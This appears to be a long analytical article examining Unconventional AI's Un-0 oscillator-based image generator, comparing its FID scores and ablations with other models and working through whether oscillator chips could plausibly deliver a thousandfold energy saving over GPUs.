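Training Un-0 is difficult because no single real picture is the correct output for a given set of random phases. The company wrote that its approach "requires a more complex loss that operates given only generated samples". The loss is the number that training is meant to reduce, and here it has to compare whole groups of pictures. To train their own model, for example, Sun and colleagues pass generated and real pictures of the same class through an existing image-recognition network, which turns each picture into a list of features. For every generated picture, they calculate a small move towards nearby real ones, minus a correction that stops the generated pictures from bunching together. They then adjust the couplings and the decoder to produce that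 move.

### How good the pictures are

Researchers usually score image generators by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much a set of generated pictures differs from a set of real ones, so a lower score is better. An image-recognition network turns each picture into a list of features, and FID compares the averages and spread of those features in the two sets. With a single feature, the formula would be (difference in averages)² + (difference in standard deviations)². FID does not rate individual pictures, and scores from different datasets are not comparable.

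| Dataset | Oscillators | Total parameters | Parameters in decoder | FID | Clean-FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 1.29 million | 0.16 million | 11.01 | 11.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,048 | 4.94 million | 0.58 million | – | 9.38 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,096 | 19.43 million | 2.33 million | 8.76 | 8.86 |
| ImageNet 64×64 | 6,656 | – | – | 8.41 | – |
| ImageNet 64×64 | 16,384 | – | – | 6.74 | – |

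The two sets of CIFAR-10 scores probably differ because they use different versions of FID. Live Science took the FID scores from the company's post, while Sun and colleagues list the others as Un-0's reported clean-FID, a variant that standardises how software resizes the pictures. The gaps of 0.10 and 0.15 are too small to affect any conclusion.

Most of Un-0's parameters are couplings. A pool of 4,096 oscillators has 4,096 × 4,096, or 16.8 million, coupling strengths if each direction has its own, which would be nearly all of the 17.1 million parameters outside the decoder. The number of couplings grows with the square of the number of oscillators, so going from 1,024 to 4,096 oscillators multiplies the parameters by 15 but improves the FID by a fifth.

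Conventional image generators do much better than Un-0 on CIFAR-10. Keller, Brodjian and colleagues (2025) built an earlier generator that uses a trained network to reverse Kuramoto synchronization step by step, and compared it with a conventional model of the same general type. According to Paper Notes' summary, *Kuramoto Orientation Diffusion Models*, the conventional model reached an FID of 3.17 over 1,000 steps (lower is better), while the Kuramoto model reached 10.79. Over 100 steps, the Kuramoto model did better, scoring 28.17 to the conventional model's 38.04. Un-0's best score is 8.76, which beats the older oscillator model but is much worse than 3.17.

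Unconventional AI says that on ImageNet at 64 by 64, Un-0 matches leading conventional methods as they were when first published, including Google's BigGAN and OpenAI's iDDPM. Nichol and Dhariwal (2021) introduced iDDPM in *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* and reported scores at this resolution of 6.92 for a version with about 100 million parameters and 2.92 for one with about 270 million. Un-0's 6.74 therefore matches the smaller iDDPM. But a pool of 16,384 oscillators coupled in both directions has about 268 million couplings, close to the parameter count of the larger iDDPM, which scored less than half as much five years earlier. The company concedes that conventional generators are "still stronger on absolute quality and parameter efficiency".

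The Next Web was wrong to call the results comparable to those of state-of-the-art diffusion models like Stable Diffusion, a stronger claim than the company made. Un-0 makes thumbnails from a list of classes, while Stable Diffusion makes large pictures from written descriptions.

Un-0's scores may reflect this particular model more than oscillators in general. Sun and colleagues built a Kuramoto model that reached a clean-FID of 5.37 on CIFAR-10 with 4,096 oscillators and 10.75 million parameters, compared with Un-0's 8.86 with 19.43 million parameters. Their paper appeared about two months after Un-0, so oscillator models still had room to improve quickly.

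### How much the oscillators contribute

Un-0's decoder is itself a neural network, and a good decoder might do most of the computation regardless of what the oscillators did. Another Hacker News commenter pointed out that this matters to the company because the more computation a conventional layer does, the less energy the oscillators can save.

In an ablation, researchers remove or disable part of a system to see what it contributed. Unconventional AI ran ablations on Un-0's dynamics and released the code so that anyone can repeat them. Sun and colleagues ran similar tests on two models of their own, one using Kuramoto oscillators and the other using Ising spins, which are values between −1 and 1 that influence one another. Each score is the average of three training runs with 4,096 elements on CIFAR-10.

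| Version | Kuramoto | Ising |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 5.41 | 6.53 |
| Couplings left at random values | 10.02 | 13.96 |
| Decoder alone, fed random numbers shifted by class | 10.14 | 18.19 |

In the Kuramoto model, random couplings barely improved the score, from 10.14 to 10.02, while trained couplings nearly halved it. This is good evidence that trained oscillators can improve an image generator.

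The bottom row, though, is a decoder with 2.33 million parameters and no oscillators, and it scored 10.14. Un-0 has a decoder of the same size, plus 4,096 oscillators and 17 million more parameters, and scored 8.86. The two groups trained their models differently, so the gap of 1.28 does not measure what Un-0's oscillators add. With Unconventional AI's training method, a decoder on its own might do far worse than 10.14. But since a small conventional network can get close to Un-0's CIFAR-10 score alone, that score does not prove that the oscillators account for most of Un-0's performance.

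Wang removed the decoder instead. In Wang's system, each pixel is the phase of one oscillator, with extra hidden oscillators in between, and every oscillator connects to only 24 others. On MNIST, a dataset of small grey images of handwritten digits, the plain Kuramoto equation scored a very poor FID of 288.77. Adding injection locking, an outside signal that pulls each phase towards preset values, improved the score to 27.6. Un-0's oscillators are far more densely connected than Wang's, so they might do better without a decoder. But the plain equation did badly even on an easy dataset, so it probably needs either a decoder or an added force.

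*A Constrained Kuramoto Gradient-Flow System Can Perform High-Accuracy Finite-Time Inference* (2026) describes a network of 74 oscillators that classifies MNIST digits. The image acts as a set of forces on 64 of the oscillators, and the other ten give the answer. Of the system's 52,906 trainable parameters, 50,176 convert pixels into forces, and only 2,656, or 5%, are couplings between oscillators.

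### What Un-0 validates

Unconventional AI says in its post that Un-0 "validates" the idea that physical hardware can run modern AI more efficiently than current chips. But Un-0 is a program that has run only on ordinary chips, so its results include no energy measurements that could support the statement.

The method is inefficient on a digital chip. Physical oscillators would all pull on one another at once, but a simulation has to calculate the pulls one time step after another. With 4,096 oscillators, each step requires calculating about 16.8 million pulls.

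Un-0 does support the narrower claim that a system obeying the Kuramoto equation, plus a small decoder, can learn to produce recognisable pictures in about 1,000 classes. If the system had failed in an ideal simulation, there would have been little reason to build the chip. Elsewhere in the same post, the company more cautiously calls the idea that physics can compute AI workloads "the bet behind Un-0".

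Real oscillators will also follow the equation only approximately, and simulations give mixed evidence on how much that matters. Wang stored each coupling with only 4 bits of precision and added random disturbances to the oscillators as they ran. The MNIST score was 29.1 with weak noise and 54.5 with noise four times as strong. Sun and colleagues found that random errors of 5% in the stored couplings changed their scores by less than 0.5. Their test was gentler in one respect, because it added no disturbances to the running oscillators. They also trained with the errors present, so their decoder may have learned to correct some of them.

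To demonstrate the energy saving the company claims, someone would have to run Un-0's trained couplings on an oscillator chip, check that the images were as good, measure the total energy used, including the decoder's, and compare it with that of a conventional generator of equal quality. The company has begun making test chips, but the saving is still a forecast because Un-0 is evidence only about the model.

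### Memory and stable training

Chatbots account for much of the demand for inference, and unlike Un-0, they have to use information that arrived much earlier. *Between Amnesia and Chaos* (Munigety, 2026) examines what this requires of a trainable oscillator network. It simulated 20 masses joined by springs, with friction, so its equations differ from Kuramoto's.

The friction, or damping, creates a trade-off between memory and stability. With strong damping, the effect of an input dies away quickly, so the network doesn't retain it. Weak damping lets the effect last, but the motion becomes chaotic, and tiny differences grow until they dominate. Both make training harder, because it depends on calculating how a small change early on affects the final result. That effect shrinks to nothing under strong damping and becomes too large to be useful when the motion is chaotic.

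If γ is the damping, the training signal fades in proportion to e^(−γt/2) over a time t. If training can still use a signal that has shrunk to a fraction ε of its original strength, the longest delay it can bridge is (2/γ) × ln(1/ε). Lower damping allows a longer delay, but γ must be high enough to prevent chaos. Munigety measured how fast two nearly identical states of the network drift apart and found that they stopped diverging at a damping of about 0.121. With that damping and ε at 5%, the maximum delay is about 49 steps.

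The actual limit was much shorter. In the test, the network received a stream of positive and negative signals and had to report which kind had come a set number of steps before the end. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. One version had its masses, springs and damping trained, while the other kept random values for these and had only its final readout trained.

| Delay in steps | Trained network | Random network |
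|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 88.0% |
| 2 | 100% | 81.8% |
| 6 | 96.1% | 79.3% |
| 8 | 83.1% | 79.4% |
| 10 | 81.2% | 79.8% |
| 13 | 76.2% | 79.6% |
| 16 | 77.9% | 75.9% |

Munigety concludes that training stops helping after about 11 steps, a fifth of the calculated limit, and suggests that learning needs a much stronger signal than the one assumed in the formula. The results indicate that the trained network's advantage over the random one had mostly gone by 8 steps. They give weaker support to the claim that the advantage later reverses, because the random network was ahead at 13 steps but the trained one was ahead again at 16, and these are averages of only three runs.

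Un-0 largely avoids this problem. Its class signal acts throughout the run, so the oscillators don't have to retain it after it ends, and the company successfully trained 16,384 of them. Chaos is still possible in principle. If each coupling is equally strong in both directions and all oscillators have the same natural frequency, as in the model from Sun and colleagues, the system always moves toward lower energy and cannot become chaotic. Un-0 has no such guarantee, because its oscillators have different natural frequencies and its class couplings run one way.

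A language model that fed words one by one into a pool of oscillators would face this trade-off. Twenty simulated springs are too few to establish the limit for thousands of oscillators, but a delay of 11 steps is far short of the thousands of words that chatbots routinely handle.

### Oscillators in a language model

Today's language models keep all the earlier words available instead of relying on a fading memory. For each word, a step called attention assigns a weight to every earlier word and blends their information in those proportions. The usual formula for the weights, softmax, raises e to the power of each word's score and divides each result by their sum. *Attention by Synchronization in Coupled Oscillator Networks* (Pasqualetti and Guo, 2026) replaces softmax with oscillators.

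In the design, every word has an anchor, whose phase is fixed by training, and a free oscillator, which the anchors pull. The strength of each pull depends on how relevant one word is to another. The free oscillator settles where the pulls balance, and the closer it is to an anchor, the more weight that anchor's word receives. Each word's weight is 1 plus the cosine of the angle between its anchor and the free oscillator, divided by the sum of these values for all the words.

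For example, if one anchor is at 0° with a pull of 3 and another is at 90° with a pull of 1, the free oscillator settles at about 18°. The cosines of its angles to the two anchors are 0.95 and 0.32, so the weights are 1.95/3.27 and 1.32/3.27, or 60% and 40%. Softmax with scores of 3 and 1 would give 88% and 12%.

Pasqualetti and Guo proved that each free oscillator has exactly one stable resting point, provided the pulls on it do not cancel out, whereas an ordinary Kuramoto network can settle into many states. They then trained small models with each kind of attention.

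| Task | Measure | Oscillators | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising ten spoken words | Accuracy, higher is better | 88.45% | 87.45% |
| Matching verbs to subjects, hard sentences | Accuracy, higher is better | 97.38% | 92.11% |
| Predicting the next word, WikiText-2 | Perplexity, lower is better | 110.67 | 99.58 |
| The same, with 32-dimensional oscillators | Perplexity, lower is better | 102.56 | 99.58 |
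| Predicting the next word, TinyStories | Perplexity, lower is better | 10.93 | 8.54 |
| The same, with 32-dimensional oscillators | Perplexity, lower is better | 9.11 | 8.54 |

The verb result overstates the oscillators' advantage because one of the five softmax training runs failed, scoring 78.14% and lowering the softmax average. The other four scored between 94% and 97%, and both methods reached 98% with a slightly larger model. The speech result shows a small but fair advantage for the oscillators, and their accuracy depended on letting the free oscillators settle. When the researchers put them at random positions instead, accuracy fell to 64%.

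In next-word prediction, the task chatbots perform, the oscillators had higher perplexity than softmax on both datasets. A perplexity of 100 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words. Unconventional AI uses Kuramoto oscillators, which have a single phase and so correspond to two dimensions. With two-dimensional oscillators, perplexity was 11% higher than with softmax on WikiText-2 and 28% higher on TinyStories. The gap narrowed to 3% and 7% with 32-dimensional oscillators, which are points moving on a sphere in 32-dimensional space.

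Pasqualetti and Guo blame the small number of dimensions, which limits the patterns of attention the oscillators can represent. The blunt weights in the two-anchor example probably hurt too. If the anchors are spread evenly around the circle, the cosines average to zero, and no word can receive more than about 2/T of the attention among T words, or about 4% for the 50-word passages in the WikiText-2 test. Sharpening the weights with an extra calculation after the readout improved perplexity by about 0.75.

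The resting place has a simple formula, so the researchers calculated it directly during training instead of running any oscillators. When they simulated the motion with two-dimensional oscillators, 84.3% of the words' oscillators settled within the standard time, and 98.7% did when the simulation ran more than 150 times longer.

The design also relies on a digital chip for most of the arithmetic. The chip first compares every word with every other word to work out the pulls. The oscillators only turn those pulls into weights, which the chip then uses to blend the words' information.

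## Where a thousandfold energy saving would have to come from

Unconventional AI wants to cut the energy used by AI computing by a factor of 1,000 within five years, but it has not published an energy measurement from any chip. Rao gave both numbers in an interview on 9 December 2025. According to TBPN Digest, the five years were for shipping manufacturable hardware. Krishnamoorthy also gave a goal of 1,000x efficiency in five years in *The next substrate for intelligence*, the company's slides for a machine-learning conference in May 2026. In the October announcement, Rao said "We are chasing a 1,000x improvement in AI compute efficiency". He also told Nellis that AI tools had put the work ahead of schedule, but the Reuters report does not give a new date.

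Some press accounts describe the saving as already achieved. Globes wrote that the chip uses a technology that "is 1,000 times more energy efficient than Nvidia's". In June, when the company had no chip, The Next Web's *Unconventional AI releases its first model* called the figure aspirational and a theoretical projection.

The baseline is vague too. Nellis compares the goal with "current offerings", Globes with Nvidia, and Bornstein and colleagues with "digital computers". The choice matters because the energy a GPU uses per answer can vary by a factor of hundreds depending on how its owner runs it.

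### The brain and the probability argument

Rao and Bornstein point out that the brain runs on 20 watts. This proves that intelligence is physically possible at that power, but doesn't show how to design such a chip. Suraj Brahmavar, a programme director at the British research funder ARIA, accepts the comparison and adds that "we just don't know how to build it" (ARIA, 2026).

The brain's lead over a GPU also shrinks when energy use is compared per operation. Caballo Compute's *Nonlinear Silicon*, an unsigned article in favour of analog chips, estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its synapses, the connections between nerve cells. It concludes that the brain does 10 to 20 times as many operations per joule as Nvidia's H100. Such estimates are very rough, but if this one is even close, most of the brain's advantage comes from needing fewer operations, which a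 more efficient circuit would not provide by itself.

Lightspeed makes the related argument that today's computers are 10 billion times less efficient than the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit (about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature). That leaves plenty of room for improvement, but the limit also applies to digital chips, so it is no reason to prefer oscillators.

The other main argument is that analog circuits can hold an AI model's probabilities directly. Bornstein and colleagues write that such chips "can theoretically operate at O(1,000x) lower power consumption", or roughly a thousandth of the power, but they don't show a calculation. Lower power also doesn't always save energy, since a chip that draws a thousandth of the power but takes a thousand times as long uses the same amount of energy.

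Un-0 fits this argument poorly. Its only randomness is in the starting phases, and conventional image generators start from random numbers too. It stores what it learned about pictures as ordinary numbers in its couplings and decoder. The argument better suits chips that use electrical noise as a source of randomness.

### One step on a digital accelerator

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. To produce one token with a typical language model, an accelerator fetches each weight from memory and uses it in one multiplication and one addition. Caballo Compute puts one fetch at 640 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), about 170 times the energy of the arithmetic. Chip designers have quoted these figures since the mid-2010s, and they describe an older manufacturing process. Both steps use less energy now, but fetching a weight still takes much more than the arithmetic.

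By Nvidia's ratings, the newer H100 chip can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, fetch 3.35 trillion bytes a second from memory and draw up to 700 watts. At full speed, a multiplication and an addition together take roughly 0.7 picojoules.

Suppose a model has 8 billion weights of one byte each. Fetching them all takes 2.4 milliseconds, and the chip uses up to 1.7 joules in that time. The arithmetic for one token needs 5.7 millijoules, or 0.3% of that. The chip uses the rest to fetch weights and to keep running while it waits for them.

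Batching reduces this waste, because one fetch of the weights then serves every request in the batch.

| Requests sharing each fetch | Maximum energy per token |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,670 mJ |
| 32 | 52 mJ |
| 295 or more | 5.7 mJ |

Real servers use more energy per token than the last row shows because they also fetch a separate KV cache for each request. Even so, the saving depends heavily on the baseline. A chip that used 1.7 millijoules per token would be a thousand times more efficient than an H100 serving one person, but only about three times more efficient than the same H100 with a full batch.

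With a full batch, eliminating data movement would not be enough for a thousandfold energy saving. By Caballo Compute's ratio, fetching takes just over a third of the energy when 295 requests share each fetch. A chip that eliminated fetching would still have to cut the energy used for arithmetic by a factor of more than 600.

Digital chips will also improve over the five years, though perhaps slowly. In *The 1000X Play for 2035*, Gopalakrishnan (2025) says designers have already cut numerical precision to 8 or 4 bits and have little room to go lower. He expects limited or no energy improvement from shrinking circuits beyond the 2-nanometre generation. Gopalakrishnan is chief technology officer of EnCharge AI, which develops analog chips, so he has an interest in this conclusion.

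### How a ring oscillator works

Any modern chip factory can make ring oscillators, because they consist of ordinary transistors. The basic part is an inverter, a pair of transistors that turns a high voltage into a low one, or a low one into a high one, after a short delay. If an odd number of inverters form a loop, the voltage never settles, because a high voltage comes back as a low one, which then comes back as a high one.

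The ring's frequency is 1 ÷ (2 × number of inverters × delay of each). A ring of five inverters, each with a delay of one nanosecond, would complete 100 million cycles a second, or 100 MHz. The ring's phase is how early or late its voltage flips compared with a reference ring.

Engineers couple two rings by putting a circuit between them that makes each flip slightly earlier or later depending on the other. In *3SAT on an All-to-All-Connected CMOS Ising Solver Chip* (2023), each oscillator runs along one row and one column of a square grid. Circuits where the rows and columns cross couple the oscillators through transistor switches.

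Most published oscillator chips solve optimisation problems, in which every oscillator has to finish either in phase with the reference or exactly opposite to it. A second signal, at about twice the oscillators' frequency, pushes them towards those two phases. Un-0 also uses the phases in between, so these chips could not run it unchanged, but their power measurements are still useful.

*Experimental Demonstration of a Reconfigurable Coupled Oscillator Platform* (2020) describes a small chip whose couplings are capacitors that can only be on or off. In *An FPGA-ASIC Co-Design Framework for Capacity-Constrained Physics-based Ising Chips* (2026), Yin, Zheng and colleagues measured a newer chip with adjustable couplings. Wang takes figures from a third chip, by Graber and Hofmann, which has far more oscillators but only about eight couplings per oscillator.

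| Chip | Process | Oscillators | Couplings | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 chip | 65 nm | 30 | 870, on or off | 1.76 mW |
| Graber and Hofmann | 28 nm | 1,440 | About 8 per oscillator, 4-bit | 460.3 mW |
| Yin and colleagues, one core | 28 nm | 45 | 990, from −7 to +7 | 24 mW |

Graber and Hofmann's chip uses about 23 microwatts per coupling, plus 113 microwatts for each oscillator. Yin and colleagues' chip uses 24 microwatts per coupling with the oscillators included. These are two different 28-nanometre designs with similar results, so the figure is a reasonable starting point. The 2020 chip used only 2 microwatts per coupling, but its couplings cannot have different strengths.

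### Adding up an oscillator chip

The energy for one picture is the power of the oscillators and couplings, multiplied by the time they run, plus the energy of getting data in and out:

energy = time × (oscillators × power of each + couplings × power of each) + conversion

Wang and Unconventional AI co-founder Achour worked out the first part for a 56-by-56 grid of oscillators that generates small grayscale images.

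1. Each oscillator uses 113.3 microwatts.
2. Each has 24 couplings at 23 microwatts, and Wang adds 10% for wiring, which makes 607 microwatts.
3. The total is about 721 microwatts per oscillator, or 2.3 watts for all 3,136.
4. The oscillators run for 1,000 cycles at 100 MHz, which takes 10 microseconds.
5. 2.3 watts for 10 microseconds is 23 microjoules.

For comparison, Wang cites an estimate that digital generators use 7 to 79 millijoules per picture. The saving would be 300 to 3,400 times, a range that includes the company's target. This is the most detailed published case for a thousandfold saving, but it covers only the analog core. Wang also warns that the extra wiring area of a real layout could increase power use.

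The saving depends heavily on the couplings being few and low in precision. The first three rows below are Wang's estimates. The last two apply Wang's formula to two of Un-0's pool sizes.

| Oscillators | Couplings per oscillator | Precision | Power | Energy in 10 microseconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,136 | 24 | 4-bit | 2.3 W | 0.023 mJ |
| 3,136 | 24 | 8-bit | 36 W | 0.36 mJ |
| 3,136 | 3,135 | 4-bit | 249 W | 2.5 mJ |
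| 4,096 | 4,095 | 4-bit | 425 W | 4.2 mJ |
| 16,384 | 16,383 | 4-bit | 6,800 W | 68 mJ |

Each extra bit of precision doubles the number of drive elements in a coupling, which increases energy use. Connecting every oscillator to every other increases it more: the saving for Wang's grid falls to a factor of 3 to 32, and a chip for the largest Un-0 model would draw as much power as several GPUs.

Energy use depends as much on running time as on power. Yin and colleagues' chip takes 77.5 microseconds for one job, including loading the couplings, making several attempts at a solution and reading out the answer. If Wang's grid took that long, its energy use would rise almost eightfold, to about 0.18 millijoules.

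In 10 microseconds, one coupling and its share of the wiring use 253 picojoules, enough energy for a fully loaded H100 to do about 360 multiply-and-adds. Wang's simulation needs about 160 per coupling, because it divides a run into 80 time steps and each step takes about two. Simulating 4,096 fully connected oscillators on an H100 would therefore take about 1.9 millijoules, less than the 4.2 millijoules estimated for a physical chip.

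That comparison assumes 8-bit arithmetic and perfect use of the GPU. It also uses a recent manufacturing process for the GPU and an old one for the oscillators, which should be more energy-efficient on a newer process. But it suggests that much of Wang's saving comes from comparing a small oscillator model with digital generators that do far more arithmetic and may make better pictures.

### The wiring problem

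A chip with 4,096 fully connected oscillators needs a circuit for each of its 16.8 million couplings, plus wires to connect them.

These circuits would not fit on one chip if they were built to the published designs. Yin and colleagues' chip measures 1.0 by 1.7 millimetres and has five cores plus a reference core, so each coupling takes up roughly 300 square micrometres. At that size, 16.8 million couplings would cover about 5,000 square millimetres, nearly six times the area of the largest chip that a foundry normally prints in one piece. Symmetric couplings, which use one circuit for both directions, would halve this area, and a newer manufacturing process would shrink it further.

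Earlier chips had the same problem. Wang compares two designs on the same 65-nanometre process, each with an area of 1.44 square millimetres. One fit 560 oscillators connected to their nearest neighbours, while the other fit only 30, each connected to all the others. Even on a chip where each oscillator connected only to the eight around it, the oscillators took up less than 5% of the area, and couplings and wiring took up nearly all the rest.

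Long wires also distort the computation. *A CMOS-compatible Ising Machine with Bistable Nodes* (2020) notes that the parts of large machines are far apart and that the wires between them add unwanted electrical effects. One of these is delay. At 100 MHz, a one-nanosecond delay shifts a signal by a tenth of a cycle, or 36°, so an oscillator at the far end responds to the wrong phase. According to *A Probabilistic Behavioral RTL Simulation Framework for Probabilistic Compute Fabrics* (2026), small timing changes can lead a ring-oscillator chip to a different solution.

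One remedy is to use several chips. Ulya Karpuzcu led the study of COBI, a chip with 59 fully connected oscillators. In the University of Minnesota's *Coupled-oscillator-based Ising chip COBI proves significantly superior in key benchmarking tests*, Karpuzcu says that physics limits how many oscillators one chip can hold, and that linking chips is a more practical way to add more. Engineers then have to work out how to divide a problem among the chips.

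The other remedy is to remove most of the couplings. By Wang's formula, 4,096 oscillators with 24 couplings each would use about 3 watts and 0.03 millijoules per picture, 144 times less than with full connections. This looks like the most plausible route to a thousandfold saving with circuits of this kind. It is unknown whether Un-0 could still make good pictures with more than 99% of its couplings removed. Wang's sparse grid relied on extra hidden oscillators, and without them its FID on handwritten digits worsened from 27.6 to 43.0.

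### Converting between analog and digital

An oscillator chip has to turn stored numbers into coupling strengths and turn phases back into numbers. The converters that do this can use more energy than the analog computation, especially in chips that convert the results after every layer of a network.

Un-0's design would avoid most of that, because it reads the phases once per picture. Fully connected oscillators have one phase each but thousands of couplings, so reading the phases should use a small part of the total energy. Yin and colleagues' measurements support this. Their chip samples each phase seven times and takes a majority vote, and its digital post-processing uses less than 4% of the chip's power.

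However, their chip only has to distinguish two phases. Distinguishing 256 phases at 100 MHz would require timing each flip to within 39 trillionths of a second, which takes a more complex circuit. A language model that used oscillators in every layer and for every token would also have to convert far more often than Un-0 does.

### Differences between circuits, and noise

No two rings on a chip run at exactly the same speed, because manufacturing leaves tiny differences between their transistors. Couplings trained in simulation might therefore produce good pictures on one chip and poor ones on another.

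Engineers can correct some of this after manufacture. Yin and colleagues gave every oscillator a few calibration bits that adjust its frequency, and the chip stayed stable between −40 and 80 °C and from 0.7 to 1.1 volts. Its answers were still approximate. They came within 5% of the best known solution almost every time and within 1% about 80% of the time, and the chip found the exact best solution about 60% of the time. An image generator could probably tolerate such errors better than a program that needs one exact answer.

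Calibration cannot correct a model whose equations are wrong. Gemo, Bonnin and Corinto (2026) explain in *Leveraging phase model reduction and equilibrium propagation for neuromorphic design optimization* that equations like Kuramoto's describe real oscillators well only when the couplings are weak. Training can strengthen the couplings until the equations no longer describe the oscillators well. Unconventional AI could limit coupling strengths during training, or train with a more detailed model of its circuits, which would be slower to simulate.

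Noise is less of a problem than in most computing because neural networks tolerate imprecise numbers. In Wang's simulations on handwritten digits, where a lower score is better, 4-bit couplings scored 27.2, about the same as 64-bit couplings at 27.6. The score rose to 32.9 with 3 bits and 53.9 with 2. Strong noise during the run did about as much harm as 2-bit couplings. A chip can reduce random errors by averaging several runs, but halving them takes four times as many runs and four times the energy.

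### Storing and reloading the couplings

If an oscillator chip has to fetch its couplings from outside memory for every picture, it loses much of its advantage over a GPU. At 4 bits each, 16.8 million couplings take up 8.4 megabytes. Loading them would use 1.3 millijoules, based on Caballo Compute's figure for the energy used by a fetch and assuming four bytes per fetch. A thousandfold saving on Wang's digital estimate would leave only 0.007 to 0.079 millijoules for the whole picture.

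Loading the couplings once and making many pictures with them spreads the loading energy across those pictures, much as a GPU shares a fetch among many requests. The design from Sun and colleagues keeps the couplings fixed, so switching class would require loading only 4,096 numbers instead of 16.8 million and would use about 0.0003 millijoules.

Wang's best model makes this harder because it uses four sets of couplings in each run. With only one set, its score on handwritten digits worsened from 27.6 to 62.7. Wang suggests three ways to change sets:

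- The chip can stop, read out the phases and load new couplings, which takes time and energy.
- It can pass the phases through four copies of the oscillator grid, which takes four times the hardware.
- It can keep all four sets in a small memory beside each coupling, which takes more area and extra timing circuits.

Wang chose the third for the simulations, but the 23-microjoule estimate has no separate entry for that memory.

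Some analog memories also leak. Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A 64-Spin All-to-All CMOS Ising Machine with Landscape Perturbation*, continuously refresh their chip's couplings to compensate. They also use the refresh to disturb the system slightly, which helped it find better solutions. Memristors, which keep their resistance without power, could make the refresh unnecessary. Gemo and colleagues use memristors in their model but say they have not fully validated them as circuit components.

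A model too large for the chip causes more trouble, because the chip has to work on it in pieces. Yin and colleagues tested this with puzzles of up to 750 variables on cores that hold 45. When an ordinary processor chose and loaded the pieces, the oscillators sat idle over 98% of the time on the largest puzzles. The processor drew 22.8 watts on average, nearly a thousand times as much as the 24-milliwatt core.

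The researchers then gave the job to a small programmable chip beside the oscillators. The oscillators were busy 62% of the time on the same large puzzles, and the combined power of the oscillator chip and its controller fell sharply, to between 0.2 and 0.27 watts. The core still accounts for only about a tenth of that power. The figure also excludes the host computer, so the total for a whole server would be higher.

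### The digital parts that remain

For a thousandfold saving, the parts that stay digital can use at most a thousandth of the original energy, even if the oscillators use none. If Un-0's decoder used each of its 2.33 million parameters once per picture, running it on a fully loaded H100 would take about 0.0016 millijoules. That is within the 0.007 to 0.079 millijoules available, but image networks often reuse each parameter at many places in a picture, which could put the decoder over the limit.

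Even with a small decoder, most of the computation can remain digital if the input step is large. A conventional network the size of the digit classifier from *A Constrained Kuramoto Gradient-Flow System Can Perform High-Accuracy Finite-Time Inference*, with 64 hidden units and ten outputs, would need 50,176 multiplications to process the pixels and another 640 to compute the outputs. If a digital chip still prepared the input, using oscillators for the rest could save about 1% of the multiplications. To save more, Unconventional AI would have to do the input step in analog circuits as well, or use models in which the oscillators do a much larger share of the computation.

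### What other unconventional chips have achieved

Developers of other chips report savings from about 30% to a millionfold, but the largest figures apply to the smallest parts of a system. AIP's *Hybrid convolutional neural network yields energy-efficient approach with analog first layer* (2026) describes light-sensitive oscillators that replace the first layer of an image classifier. Electronic Specifier's *POLYN Technology unveils first silicon-based analog AI chip* reports on an analog chip for sensor signals. TechRadar's *'More like a pendulum than a hammer'* describes Ice River, a test chip from the London startup Vaire that recovers some of the energy it uses.

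| Device | Reported result | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Light-sensitive oscillators (AIP) | 24 attojoules per operation | Core circuit only, modelled from measured devices |
| POLYN (Electronic Specifier) | Microwatts | Chip, according to the company |
| Salim and colleagues | 2.28 nanojoules per coupling and bit of precision | Chip, solving optimisation puzzles |
| COBI (University of Minnesota) | Up to about 100 times less energy than software | Solving optimisation puzzles; boundary not stated |
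| Yin and colleagues | 85 to 116 times less power than with a processor in control | Chip and controller, without the host computer |
| Ice River (TechRadar) | About 30% less power | Test chip |

Seyedeh Atiyeh Abbasi Jalal, one of the researchers behind the light-sensitive oscillators, told AIP that they used about six orders of magnitude less energy per operation than the latest GPUs. By Nvidia's ratings, an H100 uses about 0.35 picojoules, or 350,000 attojoules, per 8-bit operation, so 24 attojoules is about 15,000 times lower, or four orders of magnitude. The group has not yet built the amplifiers and readout circuits, which will also use energy. The classifier reached 92% accuracy, compared with 93% for an all-software version.

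In-memory chips do the arithmetic where the weights are stored, so the weights don't have to be fetched. Gopalakrishnan presents several analog versions as options for today but warns that manufacturing effects harm some of them. He argues for the approach in his slides but gives no measured saving there comparable to those in the table.

Thermodynamic chips use random electrical noise as part of the computation, so they fit the probability argument better than Un-0 does. Normal Computing, a US startup, has sent the design of its CN101 chip to a factory, according to TechRadar's *This chip designer you've never heard of reveals first thermodynamic silicon*, but the announcement includes no measured energy figure. Fortune (2026) calls the work an early step and names Extropic as another startup working on probabilistic chips. Speed is a difficulty for both approaches. The blog post *Physics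 as Computation* notes that thermodynamic devices must settle before they produce an answer, and they draw power while settling.

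## What NeuReality's engineers are meant to add

Naveen Rao has given two reasons for buying NeuReality. In a statement that Globes printed, he called the thousandfold goal "a systems problem as much as a physics problem", which suggests that the rest of the server has to improve along with the accelerator. He also told Nellis that research had run ahead of schedule and that the company now needs "people who can go execute and build products and scale them".

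### The rest of the server

More efficient accelerators solve only part of the power problem. Suppose, as an illustration with invented numbers, that a server draws 1,000 watts, with 700 going to its accelerators and 300 to its host processors, memory, network cards and fans. If Unconventional AI supplied accelerators that did the same work on a thousandth of the power, they would draw 0.7 watts, but the rest of the server would still draw 300. The server as a whole would be only 3.3 times more efficient, and even accelerators that used no power would barely improve on that.

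Computer designers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the same argument about speed in 1967. The next table keeps the new accelerators and varies the other 300 watts.

| Power of everything else | Total with the new accelerators | Improvement for the whole server |
|---|---|---|
| 300 W (no change) | 300.7 W | 3.3 times |
| 150 W | 150.7 W | 6.6 times |
| 30 W | 30.7 W | 33 times |
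| 3 W | 3.7 W | 270 times |
| 0.3 W | 1 W | 1,000 times |

The 70% share is realistic. In August 2025, Google published a measured breakdown of the 0.24 watt-hours of energy behind a typical text prompt to its Gemini assistant. Accelerators used 58%, host processors and their memory 25%, idle spare machines 10%, and overheads such as cooling 8%. The accelerators' share is 70% if only accelerators and hosts are counted. If everything is counted, making the accelerators a thousand times more efficient would cut the total energy by a factor of about 2.4, or slightly more because they would need less cooling.

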